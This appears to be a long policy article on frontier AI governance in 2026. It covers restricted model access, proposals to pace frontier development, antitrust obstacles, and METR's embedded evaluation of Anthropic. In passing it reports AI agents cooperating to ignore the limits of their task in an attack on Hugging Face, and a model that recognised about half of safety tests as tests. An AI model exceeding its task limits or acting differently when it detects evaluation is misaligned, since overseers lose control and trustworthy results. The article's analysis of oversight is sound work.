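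Academic researchers lost access to some of the model's most useful abilities. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic described the filters as broader than it wanted and planned to give a small number of life scientists access without them. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected to the June suspension, which Baran says they considered harmful to legitimate defensive work.

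People outside these fields learned a lot about the model's dangers but little about how Anthropic made it. The system card contains hundreds of pages of test results, but its section on training describes the data only as a proprietary mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The section on data workers says that Anthropic uses only suppliers that share its belief in fair pay, but gives no wage figures.

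### What the head start was worth

Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Glasswing was meant to let defenders use that time, and large companies seem to have done so. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

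The benefit came more slowly in open-source software. By 22 May, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were known to be fixed. That number was bound to rise, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them does not automatically favour defenders. Businesses using Claude Security fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Their staff could change the code at once. For many defenders outside Glasswing, money and programmers may therefore have mattered more than access to Mythos.

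Still, restricting access kept the model's strongest advantage, writing exploits, away from criminals for a while. Epoch's estimate and the British tests both suggest that this advantage was real, and publishing the weights in April would have given it to attackers as well as defenders. A temporary restriction was reasonable. Its length should depend on how quickly people repair software, and Anthropic could have reported the pace of repairs without naming any unrepaired flaws.

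OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers, which made it harder to avoid Anthropic's restrictions by going to a rival. Forethought had argued that a company with rivals loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself, but that pressure weakens when the rivals restrict their models too. An organisation that one company turned away might still persuade the other, but that company would also decide privately, with no right of appeal.

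Ball has called the government's role an improvised licensing regime, and the Commerce Department's language supports that description. Its letter referred to a licence, and Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials could refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. They had gained the main power that Howard feared in 2023 without Congress voting on a licence. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but told his followers that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as Paubox reported.

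A licensing statute could also protect the leading companies, but it would have to specify which models need permission and on what grounds an official may refuse it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are broad, but they would require written reasons and allow a hearing. On the day Anthropic withdrew the two models from its customers, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

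## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development

On 28 July 2026, four weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government for restrictions on how fast companies build models rather than on who may use them. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that two AI-policy nonprofits supported the employees who organised the letter, and that it later passed 1,300 signatures.

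The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which models might improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control them. They wanted society to have the option of gaining more time. But their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Unlike the pause letter of 2023, theirs did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

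This made the letter easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi noted that people could support it without believing that the time to intervene had come or agreeing on how bad the risks were. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which required little of them because it didn't commit them to anything. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Still, this warning came from people building the technology, whereas many critics in 2023 had doubted that it could do what the pause letter's signatories feared.

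### Why no company wants to slow down first

The employees wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

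Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this problem, but it may not fit. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing whatever the others do, so without a penalty, each would break a promise to slow down even if it trusted the others to keep theirs. Lawfare, however, quotes a market-leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that means this would rather slow down with the others than race, and needs only proof that they have slowed.

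A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute separates these situations. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the preprint's model has two competitors, four possible outcomes and four quantities: the capability gap between the competitors, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win.

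| Outcome | What the two competitors do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

Outside inspection could turn Trust into Safe Harmony, but it would not help in Preemption, where both competitors race even though each knows what the other is doing. In that case, someone would have to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose.

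Some companies slowed down on their own in 2026, but for weeks rather than months. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own, but commercial pressure returns when it has a product to sell.

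### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than the employees and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

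Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he reached this forecast, and that the agents in July were running with their safeguards deliberately switched off. Both points are fair. The July attack showed that agents could cooperate in ignoring the limits of their task, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the damage would grow.

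Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express lists four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei believed an extra year or two of work on controlling models could greatly reduce the danger.

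*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper was making the American critics' charge of regulatory capture, with China as the alleged victim.

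On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives them in detail:

1. Frontier companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
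3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop a model that passed a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei prefers the fifth principle to limits on computing power, which it would replace. Only frontier companies would have these duties, and states could add stricter rules to the federal ones.

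| | Employees' letter, July | Amodei, September | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now? | No, but prepare the means | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on development | None | Limits agreed among companies in democracies | A waiting period, and safety standards that rise with capability |
| Who would enforce it | Not stated | Companies and governments | Regulators |
| Role for China | Part of an international effort | Coordination at four levels | Coordination, alongside controls on chip sales |

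Anthropic also took some of these steps itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, and would delay it again if its security and safety work fell short. It transferred dozens of technical staff to that work, with more than 100 to follow. It is also testing a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can help improve the next one. Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

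Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so these models were already on sale when the pause began. Anthropic had also just gone public, and its share price rose 5 per cent the day the essay appeared. Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

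thezvi, who wants stronger measures, doubted that the first two principles would have much effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he noted that the leading companies already test their models, and that a company which wants to can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He gave Anthropic as an example, because it wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use.

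### The White House accord

Between the two essays the government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its terms. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

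- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and makes sure that someone acts on them.

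The companies will also meet to agree on standards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and created no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The layers also do not make auditors' findings public, so the accord offers ethics researchers less than SB 53 does.

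An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The signatories had written that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law as the technology develops, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering this. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

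The companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker lists four from Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's plan. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei had promised before the accord. Two months after signing the accord, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that broke the rules could endanger everyone.

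### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The accord's plan for regular meetings between rivals raises an antitrust problem, and the second step of Amodei's September plan raises a much larger one. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

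Antitrust law treats such agreements harshly because customers normally benefit when each company fears that a rival will soon offer something better. If rivals agree to improve their products slowly, each can wait longer to lower its prices or replace its old product. Customers lose this benefit even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Even under the rule of reason, the outcome for an agreement to slow AI development is uncertain, because courts usually look for benefits to competition, and a lower risk of losing control of AI is a different kind of benefit.

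Existing exemptions help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, which might cover a joint project on safety tests. Under a pacing agreement, companies would agree to do less research, and Holland & Knight advises them to involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption.

Well before the September essay, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law already permits, a request quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In September Amodei went further and asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Miller describes the request more precisely, as permission to discuss joint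 limits on the pace of development. Agreeing on a limit reduces what companies produce, but warning rivals about a way to defeat safeguards does not, so Congress could exempt such warnings without exempting agreements on limits.

Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark and Amodei's admission that coordination would need a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and endorsing a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to build less. But the suit shows why company lawyers are nervous. Other plaintiffs have sued several of the same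 companies to make them stop developing AI altogether.

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies told reporters that a waiver might strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks that could be used until Washington provides leadership. Lawfare suggested a middle course in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason, and Congress could write limited exemptions for such research.

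In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, set conditions for any policy on pacing. They wrote that it should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, should not slow the spread of existing AI, and should impose little burden if the danger proves unreal. They added that it should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. An exemption for private talks among the leading companies would have trouble meeting the last condition unless officials attended, smaller developers could take part and the public could read the results.

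A law that slowed every frontier company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement among themselves. In September, Amodei called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method, and in November he based his whole proposal on it.

### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics on the left and the right think a slowdown would suit Anthropic. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the view that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as many others are trying to catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the objection that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation.

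Il Foglio adds an economic argument about raising rivals' costs. A rule that Anthropic imposes on itself is a burden, but if the state imposes the same rule on everyone, it hurts the least prepared competitors most. Anthropic would start with an advantage because it already has evaluators in its offices. A day earlier, the same newspaper's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) was more generous. It noted that hosting evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, which makes that promise credible, while the other two steps would also bind its competitors.

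Truthout argues that the employees' letter and the open-weights letter of 24 July lead to a two-tier arrangement, in which cheap, adaptable models spread through the economy while a few companies own the strongest systems and help to write the rules for them. The letters seem opposed, since the employees call for a way to slow frontier development and the open-weights letter calls for fewer restrictions. Neither letter addresses who should own AI, how governments will use it in surveillance and war, or whether the public may refuse it.

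This is largely true of both texts. In the employees' defence, they asked only for tools, which leaves the question of ownership open, and more people will sign a short request than a programme for the whole economy. Amodei also wrote in September that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. That time would be useful, but it would not give anyone a vote, and, as Truthout fears, the companies that can explain the danger best would have the most influence over how officials used the extra time.

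The heads of the companies disagree about who should oversee frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one for stockbrokers in the United States. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to frontier models. The industry would have the most direct influence over Hassabis's body, because it would pay the people who judge it. Altman's forum would give the United States and its leading companies power over countries that cannot build such models themselves.

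Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture before he published either essay. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his reply that everything "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies. One can test this with arithmetic, because only some ways of slowing down protect the leaders.

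### Which pause closes the gap

Epoch AI's index of general capability has recently risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier. If followers are four months behind, as Epoch estimated for open models in May 2026, steady progress would put the gap at 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points at the time, because models improve in jumps.

Suppose a rule lasts six months and a developer it does not restrict keeps gaining 14 points a year. The figures in the table are relative to the leaders' level on the first day, so the followers start at −4.7.

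| Rule | Leaders after six months | Followers after six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +7.0 | +2.3 | Leaders ahead by 4.7 |
| Only the leaders pause | 0 | +2.3 | Followers ahead by 2.3 |
| Nobody may pass the leaders' starting level | 0 | 0 | No gap |
| Every developer stops where it stands | 0 | −4.7 | Leaders ahead by 4.7 |
| Everyone advances at half speed | +3.5 | −1.2 | Leaders ahead by 4.7 |

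If only the leaders pause, the followers catch up after four months and then move ahead. This fails on safety because the most capable models end up with developers who never agreed to slow down. A common ceiling also closes the gap in four months, but nobody passes the level that people consider dangerous. If the followers started 8 points behind instead, they would need nearly seven months to catch up, so six months of either rule would leave them 1 point short. The critics in Allyn's report are right about a freeze, which leaves the followers as far behind on the last day as on the first, but they are wrong about a ceiling, which narrows the gap.

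Slowing all developers equally would still favor the leaders. At half speed, the gap would stay at 4.7 points, but the followers would need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' current level. A customer who wants the best model would have to buy it from the leaders for twice as long.

Amodei's waiting period could shorten or lengthen the leading company's lead, depending on whether followers also have to wait. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months and its research stops completely during the wait, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to about nine months and cut progress from 14 points a year to about 9.3. Anthropic's 14-day trial would cut it only to about 13. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working. If a company had to wait only after advancing the frontier, which is how Anthropic applies its own trial, followers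 would be exempt and could close the gap in about a year. If followers had to wait as well, the gap in points would stay the same, but their lag would grow from four months to six.

His fifth principle resembles a common ceiling that rises for anyone who can show that a stronger model is safe. Followers can catch up to the ceiling, but the first company to prove its stronger model safe then moves ahead alone. That company would probably have a large safety team, as Anthropic does. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing the tests and helping smaller developers pass them. Safety researchers might answer that a company which has made its model safe deserves the advantage, because it gives others a reason to do the same.

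A ceiling is also hard to enforce. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and that a gap of 4.7 points on one index may disappear on another. The New Indian Express argues that the speed limit Amodei hopes to agree with China would be hard to verify. Satellites could count the missiles covered by arms treaties, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

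### What the index leaves out

The index also measures only one kind of lead. Some of what it misses would help the leaders under every rule in the table.

The first is revenue. As with the pause proposed in 2023, existing models would stay on sale, and the leaders would keep earning while they spent less on training. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A small developer that depends on investors' money might not survive six months without a better product to show them. A ceiling would spread revenue more than a freeze would, because customers could choose between equally good models by price.

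A company that kept buying chips during a pause could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended, and reopen a gap that had taken four months to close. Neither a ceiling on capability nor a waiting period prevents this. Nvidia and the big cloud companies would lose little from any of these rules, because most developers rely on them whichever model leads.

Customers switch models more slowly than model scores change. A hospital that has built its record system around one company's model has to test and adapt any replacement, so it might stay even if a rival's model were just as good. The longer a freeze lasts, the more customers the leading companies can tie to their products.

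The last omission is companies' internal use of unreleased models. If the leading company has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, its true lead over the followers is about 8.2 points rather than 4.7. A ceiling on released models would leave 3.5 of those points in place, and the company could use the unreleased model to build the next one.

For this reason it matters whether a rule covers development or only release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes to slow releases while research continues, much as drug companies test new compounds before selling them. That would protect the public from badly tested products. But after a six-month halt to releases, the leaders would have models 7 points ahead of any the public had seen, and only their own staff could use them. This would combine the secrecy that ethics researchers object to with the exclusive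 access that Forethought considers a route to a coup. Unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI model can also cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Amodei's November principles avoid the worst of this problem because they cover training and internal use, but they leave out revenue, chips and customers. In September he promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was trying to persuade companies and a government that would never accept a plan to give up their lead. But a rule that preserves the leaders' commercial advantage is closer to a freeze than to a ceiling, and his critics can fairly cite that promise against him. Diario TI notes that he has not yet said at what levels of capability the limits should apply.

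## Outside examiners inside the companies

Amodei's November principles would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees. METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much the public can learn when it relies on outsiders' reports from inside a company.

### What METR measured

From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, how much AI itself contributed, and whether anything was likely to slow the company down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that is easy to check.

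Their main published evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. They compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's earlier estimate was lower because it left out some new, unreleased models. The table also draws on Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

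| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's calculation with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's calculation with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

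METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's scoring. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. They guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading of that figure, a company that doubled its pace would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

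In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because the employees had answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more data, so it was not confident about this either.

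### What Anthropic removed, and who could check the rest

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could tell readers if the company had done so, and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it. METR submitted about 100 pages and says that Anthropic then redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company also removed the analysis of possible obstacles and the detailed list of data that METR had seen.

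Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

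HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR's description of most of the removed information as "very high-level". METR took no position on whether Anthropic had good commercial reasons to remove it. The information could be high-level and still commercially sensitive, since a rival who learned only which of several research directions had worked could save months without seeing any code. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any finding about why AI is accelerating, and Anthropic itself has asked the public to treat that acceleration as an emergency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it "pretty rich" for a company that did not appear to be slowing down much to cite the speed of others.

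Outsiders can check only part of what remains. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of internal models, which outsiders cannot run. Three of these models finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, other testers can check whether the scores hold up, but by then the company will probably have newer internal models.

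Outsiders cannot test the removed evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". METR's researchers, in turn, depended on Anthropic. They worked mainly with two of its staff and conducted about 15 interviews that avoided the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic turned down a small number of their requests for data, and they had no independent way to find records that nobody had mentioned to them, though they said Anthropic had shared more than first agreed.

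thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the complete report. A second reader with legal authority could test METR's reasoning without giving rivals the evidence. Readers outside government would still have to take somebody's word, but they could compare two judgements instead of relying on one.

### What the access revealed anyway

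Even with these limits, METR revealed what Anthropic's own publications had obscured. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was allowed to read the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the actual speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

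The public version could leave readers too certain even if every sentence in it was true, and a journalist who had only that version could not have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

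METR had criticised Anthropic publicly before. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the employee survey behind that conclusion was too small and its questions were too coarse. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would have had good reason to soften this criticism.

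In November OpenAI published a study of how AI was speeding up its own research. Mother Jones reports that the study contained richer data than METR's report and reached a much more modest conclusion, finding only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Readers therefore had more evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic, but OpenAI had selected it, while the evidence about Anthropic came from outside examiners who could see more than they published. Neither company's readers had both full data and an outsider who could say what was missing from it. Comparing the two companies is also risky, because their real rates of progress may differ as much as their methods.

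### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it examines, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to METR's *Featured Research*, these companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and METR uses this help for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company that fell out with METR could therefore withdraw both the models METR evaluates and some of the tools it works with.

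During the November study, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR disclosed the offer and has since changed its rules to require anyone in the same position to withdraw from the project. It also stated that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time. These are sensible measures, but an examiner may hope for a job long before receiving an offer, and the new rule applies only once an offer is made.

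Personal ties are harder to regulate. In May, METR disclosed "strong social ties" between some of its people and staff at the AI developers. Mother Jones notes that one METR researcher is married to a member of OpenAI's board. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to stop examining Anthropic.

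Gyges overstates the case when he says that the plan to embed METR looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR's critical review in May and its disclosure of the facts he uses are both evidence against him. But he identifies a real difficulty. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its aims during a test, and most of them learned how in the same small community. A rule against examiners with friends at an AI company would, for now, exclude most of the people able to do the work.

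### The embedded teams

The November report came from a one-off study whose researchers never had the access that embedded evaluators have. Anthropic announced an arrangement for embedded evaluators on 15 October. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space, and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

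Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It instead offers evaluators deep access and expects them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Can the evaluator publish without approval? | Evaluators |
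|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for one narrow investigation | No | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | Yes, after redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Yes, after redactions | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those of the November study, in which the company could remove anything non-public. But if the categories include training methods and computing power, Anthropic could again remove much of the same evidence.

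The company also says that evaluators should be able to publish their observations without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet that standard, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but did not specify how many people OpenAI would admit or what it could make them remove. OpenAI had previously let outsiders investigate one incident, the July attack on Hugging Face. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters follow-up published by CNA, cites a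 person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about the limits on access.

Either company can end its arrangement, because no law requires it to admit outside examiners. An abrupt end would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has shareholders who would hear about it, and this gives METR some protection. But a company can quietly weaken an examiner's role by answering questions more slowly or holding important meetings without the examiner.

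Six people may also be too few. The November study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work, to answer one question about one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the embedded team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather have the team than not.

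#### Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic's plan for a larger workforce relies on Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It adds that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

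Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but its independence is more doubtful. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damaging report about a leading model could hurt its own sales. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. A joint investment of this size may not break that rule, but readers can't tell without seeing the contract.

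### Bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that American regulators station inside the largest banks. Auditors who check listed companies' accounts are another precedent. The evaluators compare favourably on only one of five points.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | Bank examiners | Auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of entry | None | Yes, by statute | The law requires an audit, and an auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
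| Who chooses them | Anthropic | The regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Who pays | Donors, while Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Mainly the banks, through compulsory charges | The company |
| Legal duty to report | None | To the regulator | To the board, then to the government if the board ignores serious illegality |
| What the public sees | Reports with redactions | Formal orders, but not the examination reports | A short opinion, but not the evidence behind it |

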